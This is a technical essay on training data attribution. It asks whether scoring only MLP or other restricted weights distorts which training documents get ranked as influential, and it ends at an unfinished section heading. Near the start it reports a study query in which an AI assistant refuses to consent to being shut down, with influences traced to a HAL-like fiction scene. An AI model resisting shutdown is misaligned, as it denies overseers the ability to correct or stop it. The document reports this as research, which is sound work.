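# Does restricting data attribution to some layers distort which training documents get blamed?

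## How training documents are scored, and which weights get left out

Training data attribution estimates how much each document in a model's training set contributed to one of the model's outputs. A language model learns by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts a very large body of text well. This process leaves no record of which text shaped which output, so attribution methods try to recover the link. For a chosen output, called the query, they give every training document an influence score and rank the documents by it.

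Researchers use these rankings to debug models and to choose better training data. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, treat them as a possible basis for crediting and paying the people whose writing went into a model. The rankings are also used in safety research. One query in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 52 billion weights, the top-ranked documents included a science fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. This suggests the assistant was imitating stories, though that conclusion depends on the ranking being accurate.

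Most methods use the model's weights to score training documents, and most of them leave out some weights to save computation. Grosse and colleagues, for instance, used only the weights in one type of layer. If including the other weights would have ranked different documents highest, the attribution could be wrong.

### The influence score

Attribution estimates how a model's output would change if a document had counted for more, or for less, in training. Deleting the document, retraining the model and comparing the two models would give an exact answer for the document's removal. But Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this is infeasible for any interesting number of documents.

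The influence function, which Koh and Liang brought from robust statistics into deep learning in 2017, replaces the deletion with a very small change. Training minimises the average loss over N documents, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Now add a little extra weight ε on one document, z:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_{\theta}\big[\text{average loss}(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta)\big]$$

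Here L(z, θ) is the loss on z for a model with weights θ. Setting ε to 1/N is equivalent to adding a second copy of the document, and setting it to −1/N is equivalent to removing it. Near ε = 0, the best weights change with ε at the rate −H⁻¹r, where r is the gradient of the loss on the document and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying this rate by the query's gradient gives the rate at which the output changes.

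All of this assumes a model that has reached a unique best set of weights. Large networks never get there, and H can then have zero or negative curvature in some directions, which wrecks the inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore use the Gauss-Newton matrix G, an approximation to H without negative curvature, and add a small constant λ along its diagonal:

$$\text{influence score}=q^{\top}(G+\lambda I)^{-1}r$$

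In this formula, q is the query gradient, r is the document gradient, G is the curvature matrix and λ is the damping. Each gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the direction that training on the query or the document would move that weight. A positive score means more training on the document would make the query's output more likely.

The curvature matrix can reverse the ranking of two documents. Suppose a model has two weights, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and the documents' gradients are (2, 0) and (0, 1). The plain dot products are 2 and 1, so the first document ranks higher. But if the loss has curvature 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, and damping is negligible, the scores become 0.2 and 1, and the second document ranks higher. Where the loss curves steeply, no single document can move the weight far because the rest of the training data constrain it. Damping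 matters in nearly flat directions, where dividing by a curvature close to zero would otherwise make the score mostly noise.

Even the complete formula only estimates the effect of nudging an already trained model towards the document while keeping its weights and outputs close to their current values. This is narrower than the effect of retraining. Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against this narrower effect, but left open how well it matches what happens in real training.

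TracIn is a simpler score, with no curvature matrix. In the form that Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, work from, it adds up dot products over copies of the model saved during training, each multiplied by the learning rate η at that point (the sign here makes helpful documents positive):

$$\text{TracIn}=\sum_{c}\eta_c\,q_c^{\top}r_c$$

When only the final model is available, this reduces to a single dot product of the two gradients. Cosine similarity divides that dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so only their directions affect the score.

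Dividing the dot product by the gradients' lengths can greatly change which documents rank highest. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched 365 million web passages for the sources of facts that an 8-billion-weight model had learned. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a passage stating the fact always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Ranking by dot product scored 0.003. Dividing by the lengths, with the rest of the method unchanged, raised the score to 0.252, largely because long, irrelevant passages have large gradients and had ranked near the top. A comparison of restricted and full scores therefore needs to use the same formula for both, or the formula may account for the whole difference.

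### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding table. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block has an attention part, whose query, key, value and output matrices move information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, called the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An output head then uses the last vector to predict the next token. Transformers also have normalisation weights, but too few to matter for a count.

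*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) gives the size of every matrix in AMD-OLMo-1B, a model with 1.2 billion weights. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures give roughly the following shares.

| Model | MLP | Attention | Embeddings and output head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 64% | 9% | 27% |
| AMD-OLMo-1B | 68% | 23% | 9% |
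| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 11% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80% | 17% | 3% |

MLP weights make up the majority of every model. Attention's share varies a good deal, partly because the Qwen models use smaller key and value matrices. In the 7B model, for example, 28 query heads share 4 key-value heads. Within the Qwen family, the embeddings shrink from over a quarter of the model to almost nothing as the models grow, so skipping them leaves out a larger share of the small models that are practical for researchers to experiment on. These shares are based on weight counts, and a small matrix may still carry a lot of the influence.

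### How EK-FAC makes the curvature matrix affordable

For a model with 7 billion weights, G would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EK-FAC, the approximation that Grosse and colleagues scaled up to 52 billion weights, builds on an older method called K-FAC. K-FAC treats the weight matrices as independent, so G splits into one block per matrix. Within a block, it uses the fact that the gradient at a single token is the product of two vectors, the input to the matrix and the gradient at its output. It estimates separately how the inputs vary together and how the output gradients vary together, then combines the two estimates into an approximate block. A matrix with M inputs and P outputs then needs M² + P² numbers instead of (MP)². EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each of them. Damping then adds λ to each measured value, and inverting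 the block means dividing by the result. Since the blocks are independent, the score is a sum with one term per weight matrix, and leaving a matrix out means dropping its term.

Attention is considered hard to handle with K-FAC. The original K-FAC assumed an MLP in which each matrix acts once per example. In a transformer the same matrix acts on every token, so a document's gradient is a sum of products, and the terms can be correlated. If the tokens were independent, the curvature would grow in proportion to their number T; if they were all identical, it would grow with T². Real text falls somewhere in between, and where it falls depends on the direction. Grosse and colleagues suggest that grammatical roles are largely independent from token to token, while topics persist over long stretches. Earlier researchers had worked out extra assumptions for image and recurrent networks, but it was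 unclear whether these held for transformers. Choe and colleagues attribute a weak result of their own on GPT-2 to the lack of a K-FAC specialised for transformers.

But the MLP matrices of a transformer also act on every token, so they present the same difficulty. Grosse and colleagues handled this by fitting the two tables as if the tokens were independent, then using the exact summed gradients in the correction step. This method works for any matrix that multiplies its input, including the four in attention. Memory does not explain the omission either. By their formula, EK-FAC needs extra storage of M/P + P/M + 1 times the size of the matrix, which is 3 times for a square attention matrix and 5.25 times for an MLP matrix with four times as many outputs as inputs. Attention was harder mainly because K-FAC was first developed for MLPs and its extension to transformers was still unsettled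 in 2023.

### The usual restrictions and the reasons for them

Researchers commonly leave weights out to save memory and compute. A single full gradient of the 1.2-billion-weight model takes up about 4.7 GB, and scoring a whole training set means computing one for every document, which takes about as much compute as a full pass of training. Hinterleitner and colleagues complain that researchers often pick the subset of weights ad hoc and rarely justify the choice with systematic evaluation, and the published work mostly supports that complaint.

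Choe and colleagues trace the practice of scoring only the last layer, or the last few, to Koh and Liang's 2017 paper and to later work by Schioppa and colleagues, who wanted to avoid the computation the other layers require. Yeh and colleagues note that papers often don't state this choice, so it appears only in the code. They object to using only the last layer because its scores for different examples tend to be large and to cancel each other out. Choe and colleagues also cite later studies that found that a subset of layers isn't enough to capture a document's overall influence.

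**Word embeddings.** Yeh and colleagues used the opposite end of the network, the word embeddings. For each word that the document and the query share, their score, TracIn-WE, compares the two texts' gradients on that word's embedding. This takes little compute. The gradient reflects context, even though the embedding itself contains none, because it reaches the embedding through every layer above. Documents that share no words with the query can still be compared through the special tokens that mark the start and end of each text.

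A layer still affects the scores when its weights are left out, because the gradients for the remaining weights flow through it. A restricted score estimates how the output would change if the document could affect only the chosen weights and the rest stayed fixed.

Grosse and colleagues score documents using only the MLP weights. They chose these weights for simplicity, because they make up most of a transformer, and because Meng and colleagues had earlier located factual knowledge in the MLP layers by causal tracing, which damages and restores a model's internal states. They concede that the restriction "probably misses some patterns of influence that pass through the remaining parameters", and list it among the paper's main limitations.

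Simplicity is a fair reason for a first attempt at this scale, but the other two reasons are weaker. The number of weights in a layer is a poor guide to how much influence passes through it, and the evidence about stored facts doesn't cover the role-play, mathematics, programming and translation that many of the paper's queries involve. Ruis and colleagues adopted the MLP-only method for models with 7 and 35 billion weights, but they mainly studied mathematical reasoning, where that evidence is even less relevant. Leaving out attention also reduces computation only modestly. For Qwen2.5-7B, an MLP-only score still needs three quarters of the gradient entries, and computing them still requires running the backward pass through attention.

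**LoRA adapters.** LoRA fine-tunes a model with less compute by freezing the original matrices and training small added ones, called adapters. The attribution methods DataInf (2023) and LESS (2024) take gradients only on these adapters. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce rankings based on cosine similarities of LoRA gradients, which makes scoring 35 times faster than computing the gradients on the target model. The encoder will presumably reproduce any errors in those rankings as well.

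Whether scoring only the adapters counts as a restriction depends on how the model was trained. If the developer trained only the adapters, the restricted score is the same as the full score for that fine-tuning run, because no other weights changed. If fine-tuning changed all the weights, or if the behaviour in question comes from pretraining, the adapters are a proxy for weights that the score leaves out. Choe and colleagues make a related objection, that LoRA-based methods apply only to fine-tuning.

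Random projection, which papers often discuss alongside these methods, instead multiplies the gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter vector, so every included weight contributes a little to every entry. Chang and colleagues compress their gradients to 65,536 numbers this way. The compression loses detail, but it does not systematically favour one part of the model.

### What current tools include

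Technical limits no longer force researchers to score only MLP weights. TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues presented in 2024, uses every weight except the token embeddings. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues compared their own library with LogIX, Kronfluence and Bergson on Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion weights. The benchmark covered all seven matrices in each block, four from attention and three from the MLP, for both EK-FAC and simpler scores. Their library ran EK-FAC on the 110-billion-weight model with four GPUs.

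Bergson, a library from the research group EleutherAI, likewise includes all linear layers unless the user filters some out. The example filter in its documentation removes every MLP layer, the reverse of what Grosse and colleagues did. Users can also split attention gradients by head, which makes it easy to examine what attention adds.

The embeddings and the output head are the parts that studies still tend to leave out. Liu and colleagues exclude both from their speed benchmark, even though their library can handle embedding layers. By the shares above, these two parts make up 3% of the largest Qwen2.5 model and 27% of the smallest. A "full score" in this literature therefore usually means a score from all the weights that a study chose to include or was able to include.

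### Three yardsticks for a distorted ranking

To call a ranking distorted one needs something to hold it against, and researchers have used three things.

The test that takes the least compute is to compare the restricted score with the full score, which uses all the weights. Both scores are computed in the same model, without retraining, to see how closely their rankings of the training documents agree. If the rankings differ, leaving out weights changed the result. But the full score is itself an estimate, so the difference doesn't show which ranking is closer to the truth.

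Measuring the effect of retraining comes closer to answering the original question. Yeh and colleagues delete the top-ranked examples for a query, retrain the model several times and measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes. Liu and colleagues replay a short training run with a single sequence missing. Choe and colleagues also use the linear datamodeling score (LDS). To compute it, researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing half of the data, for example, and add up the influence scores of the documents in each subset to predict how a model trained on it will do on the query. They then train those models and compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the results. Choe and colleagues retrained models up to 1,800 times for this, using models no larger than GPT-2. Nobody can do this for the pretraining of a large model, so this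 kind of evidence comes from small models and from fine-tuning.

The last test is whether the method finds a source that the researcher already knows. Hinterleitner and colleagues paraphrased 988 fine-tuning examples and checked whether gradient similarity picked the original out of five candidates. Chang and colleagues used facts paired with the Wikipedia sentences that state them. Such tests have a clear right answer, but a document that states a fact may not be where the model learned it.

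These measures can disagree badly. On the Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25, a classical keyword search that doesn't use the model. BM25 was much better at finding sentences that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.592 against TrackStar's 0.365. They then gave the model one extra training step on each top-ranked sentence, as a low-compute substitute for retraining. TrackStar's top-ranked sentences raised the probability of the right answer by 0.90% on average, and BM25's by 0.41%. Even the sentences known to state the fact raised it by only 0.52%.

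Hinterleitner and colleagues found that random projection reproduced the similarities of the full gradient almost perfectly, yet a small set of weight matrices was better than the full gradient at finding the paraphrased original. A greedy algorithm built that set by adding, at each step, the matrix that most improved retrieval. Leaving out the other matrices therefore distorts the scores relative to the full gradient, even though it improves retrieval of the known source.

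Retraining can show whether leaving out weights distorts the ranking of documents only if the experiment also tests the full score. Ruis and colleagues deleted fine-tuning examples according to their MLP-only scores, and the retrained models lost more accuracy than after random deletion. That is good evidence that MLP-only scores pick up something real. But the experiment had no all-weights version, so it doesn't show how much better the ranking would have been with attention included.

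## What leaving out weights does to a score and a ranking

Simple algebra shows how much a ranking can change when a study leaves out some weights, and which measurements would reveal the change. The share of weights that the study keeps would not reveal it.

### A sum with one term per weight matrix

EK-FAC's curvature matrix is block-diagonal: it has zeros wherever two different weight matrices would interact. The score is therefore a sum with one term per matrix, which Grosse and colleagues write as:

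$$q^{\top}(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}r=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}q_\ell^{\top}(\hat G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}r_\ell$$

Here ℓ indexes the model's weight matrices, q_ℓ and r_ℓ are the parts of the query's and the document's gradients that belong to matrix ℓ, and Ĝ_ℓ is that matrix's curvature block. TracIn's score splits the same way, because a dot product is a sum over weights.

A restricted score keeps some of these terms, which sum to K, and drops the rest, which sum to O. The full score is K + O. If O is the same for every document, dropping it shifts every score equally and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking also stays the same if O always rises with K. Two documents change places only when the one with the lower K has the higher O, and the gap in O is larger than the gap in K.

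Three invented documents show how badly this can go:

| Document | MLP term | Attention term | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −3 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The MLP terms make up 25 of the 26 total points (96%), but the MLP-only ranking (A, B, C) is the reverse of the full ranking (C, B, A).

Attention looks less important than it is partly because its positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Counting every term as positive would raise its share to 7 points out of 32, but that wouldn't fix the problem. Adding 1,000 to each MLP term reduces attention's share to below 0.3% by either count, yet the ranking is still exactly reversed. A ranking depends on the differences between documents, and a part of the model can supply nearly all of every score while contributing little to those differences.

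So a part's share of total influence doesn't limit the error in the ranking. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, suggest that analysis of large models can focus on the MLP weights because these play the proportionally greater role. That may be a good policy, but it doesn't follow from the MLP weights' larger share of influence.

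### Why a high correlation can hide a different top ten

The correlation between the restricted and the full score is more informative, since it does depend on differences between documents. Let σ_K and σ_O be the standard deviations of the kept and omitted terms across documents, and ρ the correlation between the two. Then

$$\operatorname{corr}(K,\,K+O)=\frac{\sigma_K+\rho\,\sigma_O}{\sqrt{\sigma_K^2+\sigma_O^2+2\rho\,\sigma_K\sigma_O}}$$

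The formula doesn't include the averages of K and O, so adding 1,000 to every MLP term made no difference. In the example, the attention terms vary twice as much as the MLP terms and in the opposite direction (ρ = −1), so the formula gives a correlation of −1.

Unlike the share, the relative spread of the omitted terms limits how low the correlation can fall. If the omitted terms vary less than the kept terms, the correlation is at least √(1 − σ_O²/σ_K²), whatever ρ is. This minimum is about 0.87 when the omitted terms have half the spread of the kept terms, and about 0.94 when they have a third.

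Even when the restricted and full scores are highly correlated, their top documents can differ, and those are the ones researchers mostly read. Suppose there are a million documents whose kept and omitted terms follow independent normal distributions, and the omitted terms have a third the standard deviation of the kept ones. The correlation is then 0.95, but on average only about five of the restricted score's top ten documents are also in the full score's top ten.

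The top of the list is fragile because its documents have similar scores. In units of σ_K, the first and tenth documents by restricted score are about 0.6 apart, and some forty more lie within 0.4 below the tenth. The omitted terms of two documents typically differ by nearly 0.5, which is enough to reorder this group thoroughly. The reordering barely changes the correlation, because the correlation is an average over a million documents and nearly all of them are far from the top. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since swapping the 10th document with the 40th lowers it exactly as much as swapping the 500,010th with the 500,040th.

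Grosse and colleagues found that real influence scores have a heavier tail than a bell curve, roughly a power law, so a few documents score far above the rest. Wider gaps at the top make it harder for a modest omitted term to reorder the leading documents. But the omitted terms may also have a heavy tail, and then a document could be in the full top ten because of one very large attention term. An MLP-only score might rank that document in the middle of the list. Anyone comparing two scores should therefore report how much their top tens or top hundreds overlap, as well as the correlation.

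An omitted term may also be mostly noise, in which case dropping it improves the ranking.

### Interactions between kept and omitted weights

The sum above relies on the zeros outside the blocks, and those zeros are an approximation. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, give the formula for what belongs there:

$$G_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}J_i(x_k)^{\top}H_k\,J_j(x_k)$$

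J_i describes how the model's outputs change when the weights in group i change, and H_k is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs on example k. The entry is large when two groups of weights change the outputs in similar ways. Attention and MLP weights plausibly do this, since both kinds of layer add their results to the same running vector for each token.

To see what a restricted score misses when these entries are not zero, split the damped curvature matrix into kept and omitted weights:

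$$G+\lambda I=\begin{pmatrix}A&B\\B^{\top}&D\end{pmatrix}$$

A holds the curvature among the kept weights, D the curvature among the omitted ones, and B the interactions between the two. Inverting this matrix amounts to solving two linked sets of equations, and Gallier (2019), in *The Schur Complement and Symmetric Positive Semidefinite (and Definite) Matrices*, does so by solving for one set of unknowns and substituting the result into the other equations. What remains for the omitted weights is the matrix S = D − BᵀA⁻¹B, called the Schur complement. Putting the resulting inverse into the influence score and collecting terms gives

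$$\text{full score}=q_K^{\top}A^{-1}r_K+(q_O-B^{\top}A^{-1}q_K)^{\top}S^{-1}(r_O-B^{\top}A^{-1}r_K)$$

where the subscripts K and O mark the parts of each gradient on the kept and omitted weights.

The first term is the restricted score, and the second is everything that score misses. The last bracket starts with r_O, the document's own gradient on the omitted weights, and corrects it for the movement of the kept weights. When training on the document shifts the kept weights, the gradient on the omitted weights changes, and they move in response to that change too. S is the curvature of the loss in the omitted weights when the kept weights are free to readjust. If B is zero, both corrections vanish, S becomes D, and the second term reduces to the omitted term of the block-diagonal sum.

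If B is not zero, omitted weights can change the ranking even when the query doesn't depend on them directly. Take a model with two weights and the curvature matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The query's gradient is (1, 0), so moving the second weight has no direct effect on the output. If we keep only the first weight, a document with gradient (4, 3) scores 4/2 = 2 and a document with gradient (3, 0) scores 3/2 = 1.5. Adding a block-diagonal term for the second weight changes neither score, because the query's gradient there is zero. With the complete inverse, the scores are 1.67 and 2, so the second document ranks first.

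The two weights have overlapping effects on the training loss. The first document pushes both weights, and the second weight accounts for some of the change, so the first moves less than it would alone. The second document pushes only the first weight, but the second weight moves the other way to compensate, which lets the first move further. An EK-FAC score that covers every weight in the model would still get this example wrong.

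How much the interactions matter in practice is uncertain. To test influence scores against retraining, Hong and colleagues trained small networks on random halves of a set of 1,617 images of handwritten digits, about 5,000 times for each setting. They first computed the scores with the exact Hessian, then introduced the usual approximations one at a time, ending with K-FAC. The linear datamodeling score, which measures how well influence scores predict the results of retraining, fell as a result. Removing interactions between layers accounted for 9% of the total fall in networks of depth 1, 25% at depth 4 and 26% at depth 8.

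The problem seems to grow with depth, which would be worrying for transformers with dozens of layers, but the pattern is less consistent than those three figures suggest. In wider networks of depth 1, the same step accounted for 25% to 47% of the fall. The paper's direct measurement is clearer evidence, because the share of curvature lying between layers rose strongly with depth. However, the paper tested no transformers, and it cites a theoretical result that interactions between layers shrink, relative to the curvature within layers, as the number of possible outputs grows. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so the problem may be smaller for them, but the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation.

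Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that a more accurate inverse can improve attribution. Their method, ASTRA, starts from EK-FAC's answer and corrects it over hundreds of steps towards the answer the complete matrix would give. On a convolutional network, with scores averaged over several training runs, the linear datamodeling score rose from 0.25 to 0.6. But the same steps also correct EK-FAC's errors within each block, so we can't credit the whole gain to interactions between layers.

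A score computed from the complete inverse doesn't split into a separate term for each matrix, and the extra steps take a lot of compute for every query. Most work on large models uses the approximation. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), for example, still sets all curvature between layers to zero.

### What would happen if only the kept weights could move

The restricted score is also the influence function for a model whose omitted weights are frozen at their trained values. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) derives the influence function by letting every weight adjust when a document counts for slightly more. With the omitted weights frozen, only the kept weights adjust, at the rate −A⁻¹r_K. Multiplying this rate by the query's gradient on those weights, with the sign chosen so that helpful documents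 score positive, gives the restricted score q_KᵀA⁻¹r_K.

So a restricted score measures something slightly different: how the output would change if the document counted for more and only the included weights could adapt. Grosse and colleagues describe their MLP-only score as treating attention and the other weights as fixed.

EK-FAC makes a stronger assumption because it also ignores interactions among the kept matrices. An MLP-only EK-FAC score is the sum of the effects of changing each MLP matrix alone while every other matrix in the model stays frozen. An all-weights score is the same kind of sum over more matrices.

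*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which everything is frozen except a final linear layer and a document changes that layer by one small training step. The document's effect on the query is then exactly proportional to the dot product of the features that the frozen model computes for the two texts. A plain similarity score is therefore a correct measure of influence for a model that learns only in its last layer, by one step. This result does not establish whether the score is a good measure for a model that learned in all its layers.

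The same caution applies to MLP-only scores. Pretraining changed every weight, so a calculation that traces a behaviour to training documents should normally let every weight change too. A researcher who wants to know how training on a document would change the MLP layers of a finished model can use the restricted score, but reporting that score as the document's influence on the whole model is misleading.

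Even the full score differs from the result of retraining, because neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions (*Under the Influence*, 2026). Freezing some of the weights adds another error. The errors could cancel, and we can't use algebra to rule that out for any particular model.

### Kept gradients pass through the omitted layers

A restricted score still contains a good deal of information from the omitted layers. For example, an MLP matrix's gradient at a token is the product of the matrix's input and the gradient at its output, and attention affects both. Earlier attention layers mix information from preceding tokens into the input. The gradient at the output travels back through later attention layers, which bring in the model's errors on later tokens.

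Grosse and colleagues found that a training text had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. When the order was reversed, the influence fell to nearly zero. They computed these scores for MLP weights only, and an MLP handles each token separately, so the scores could hardly have depended on the order of two phrases without information that had passed through attention.

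Consider a toy model with one weight per layer and output y = w₂w₁x, and let e be the slope of the loss with respect to y. The gradient on w₁ is e·w₂·x, so it depends on the current value of w₂ even if the score leaves w₂ out. The gradient on w₂ is e·w₁·x. Both gradients contain the factors e and x, so for any query, the two layers' terms in a TracIn score are in the same ratio for every document. Leaving out w₂ therefore shrinks all the scores by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking.

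In a real transformer, the terms for different matrices only partly share factors like these. This gives some reason to hope that kept and omitted terms are positively correlated, which would raise the correlation between restricted and full scores. But the gradient on an MLP matrix reflects the attention layers' current weights, not how the document would change them. A document might mainly train the model to attend to a name earlier in the text. If most of that change is in the query and key matrices, an MLP-only score would largely miss it, even though every gradient it used had passed through attention.

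### Cosine similarity

With cosine similarity, leaving out weights does more than drop terms. Hinterleitner and colleagues write the similarity over a chosen set 𝒮 of weight matrices as a sum of dot products divided by the lengths of the two gradients on that set:

$$\cos_{\mathcal S}(q,r)=\frac{\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal S}q_\ell^{\top}r_\ell}{\sqrt{\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal S}\lVert q_\ell\rVert^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal S}\lVert r_\ell\rVert^2}}$$

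The length of the query's gradient is the same for every document, so it can't affect the ranking. The length of a document's gradient can affect it, and using fewer matrices shortens each document's gradient by a different factor.

When scores are divided by gradient length, leaving out weights can change the ranking even if every omitted dot product is zero. Suppose one document's gradient has a dot product of 6 with the query's on the kept weights, a length of 3 there and a length of 4 on the omitted weights. Its full length is 5, since the squares add. A second document's gradient has a dot product of 5 and a length of 4 on the kept weights, and is zero on the omitted ones. Leaving aside the query's length, the restricted scores are 6/3 = 2 and 5/4 = 1.25, so the first document ranks higher. With all weights included, the first document's score falls to 6/5 = 1.2 while the second's stays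 at 1.25, so the second document ranks higher.

The full score penalizes the first document because much of its gradient is unrelated to the query. The restricted score can't penalize unrelated gradient on the omitted weights, so a document that teaches the model many unrelated things through attention would look more specific to the query than it is.

When restricted and full cosine rankings disagree, the cause may be the terms missing from the dot product or the changed gradient lengths. An intermediate score separates the two by taking the dot product over only the kept weights but dividing by the length of the full gradient. If its ranking matches the full cosine ranking, the changed lengths caused the disagreement, and researchers could keep the restricted dot product and correct only the division.

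## Where transformers store facts

Grosse and colleagues left attention out of their influence scores partly because earlier research had located factual knowledge in the MLP layers. If attention weights hold little factual knowledge, the terms that an MLP-only score drops should be small for factual queries and shouldn't change the ranking much. But this argument also requires that the documents that taught the model a fact have their relevant gradients on the MLP weights. Most of the research examines where a finished model recalls a fact and doesn't measure gradients.

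### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which computations inside a model produce "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally, and the researchers record its activations, the vectors that each layer computes for each token.
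2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "Space Needle". The model loses track of the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one clean activation back, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest from there.

The effect of an activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. A large effect means the activation carried information that the answer depended on.

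Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 factual statements on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back a single layer's state at the last token of the subject recovered as much as 8.7 points. Putting back only the MLP layers' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer.

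A further test held the MLP outputs at their corrupted values while restoring an earlier state. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, so the restored information must have been working through the MLPs above them. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead made no comparable difference.

From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that a middle MLP layer takes in a vector identifying the subject and adds what the model has memorised about that subject, and that attention in the upper layers then copies the result to the end of the sentence. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that take spoken input, with the largest effects in mid-layer MLPs and modest but widespread effects in attention.

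Even at the subject token, where MLPs dominate, attention had about a quarter of the MLPs' effect. A component with a small share of the effect can still change the ranking of training documents.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The idea that MLPs work as memories is older than causal tracing. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) writes an MLP layer as

$$\text{MLP}(x)=f(xK^{\top})\,V$$

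The layer compares its input x with each row of K, called a key. The function f turns each result into a coefficient, and the layer adds up the rows of V, called values, weighted by these coefficients. This is almost the formula for a neural memory, a component designed for storage. The paper conjectures that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next.

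Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, on a related idea. They treat the second matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a table that returns a value v when multiplied by a key k. To replace a fact, they compute the key k\* that the layer produces for the subject, find the value v\* that would make the model give the new answer, and change the matrix to

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

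Λ is proportional to v\* − Wk\*, the gap between the desired value and the one the matrix currently returns. C records how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that other text uses heavily. K-FAC's matrix of input variation plays a similar role in an influence score.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* tested the editing method ROME by inserting false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, in 7,500 test cases. After editing, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects whose facts should not have changed, the right answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer also made the new answer more probable in every case, but the score on similar subjects fell to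 40.4%. ROME generalised best when it edited the middle layers at the subject's last token, roughly the location that tracing had identified.

A single MLP matrix can hold a new fact. Small transformers can also use MLPs built to store facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) reports that swapping one set of stored facts for another raised the loss on other tokens by only about 3%. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) calls the editing literature strong evidence that MLPs are "a locus of factual storage", which rightly leaves open whether other components store facts too. Meng and colleagues note that any linear operation can act as a key-value store, and attention's value and output matrices are linear.

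### What attention does during recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J recall facts. They disabled parts of each model and measured the effect on recall, using about 1,200 prompts per model.

Their results support part of the MLP account. By the middle layers, the vector at the subject's last token encodes many words related to the subject, such as "football", "NFL" and "quarterback" for Joe Montana. Switching off ten consecutive early MLP layers in GPT-2 reduced the rate of such words by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

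The model then extracts the attribute needed to complete the prompt, mostly through attention. For 68.2% of the prompts given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer's output at the last token ranked the predicted answer above every other word. The figure for MLP layers was 31.3%. Before attention extracted the answer, it ranked only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's vector, so attention was doing more than copying a finished answer.

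Geva and colleagues then examined the attention weights. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, they found a head whose value and output matrices map the subject to the attribute directly. To test this, they passed the subject's token embeddings through the head and checked whether the answer was among the ten highest-scoring words. This is only an approximation, since a head normally receives a vector that earlier layers have already transformed. But it suggests that attention weights hold some facts, even in the kinds of model that the MLP account was based on.

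The balance between attention and MLP layers also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) disabled attention and MLP outputs in several model families and found that recall in Qwen-based models relies mostly on early attention layers. Attention makes up only 9% to 17% of the weights in the Qwen2.5 models listed earlier, so restricting attribution to the components with the most weights would leave out the part those models depend on most. However, the result doesn't establish that Qwen's attention weights store the facts. Disabling early attention may also stop a model from joining the pieces of a name into one subject, and the paper lists subject tokenization as one possible explanation.

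### Does successful editing confirm the location?

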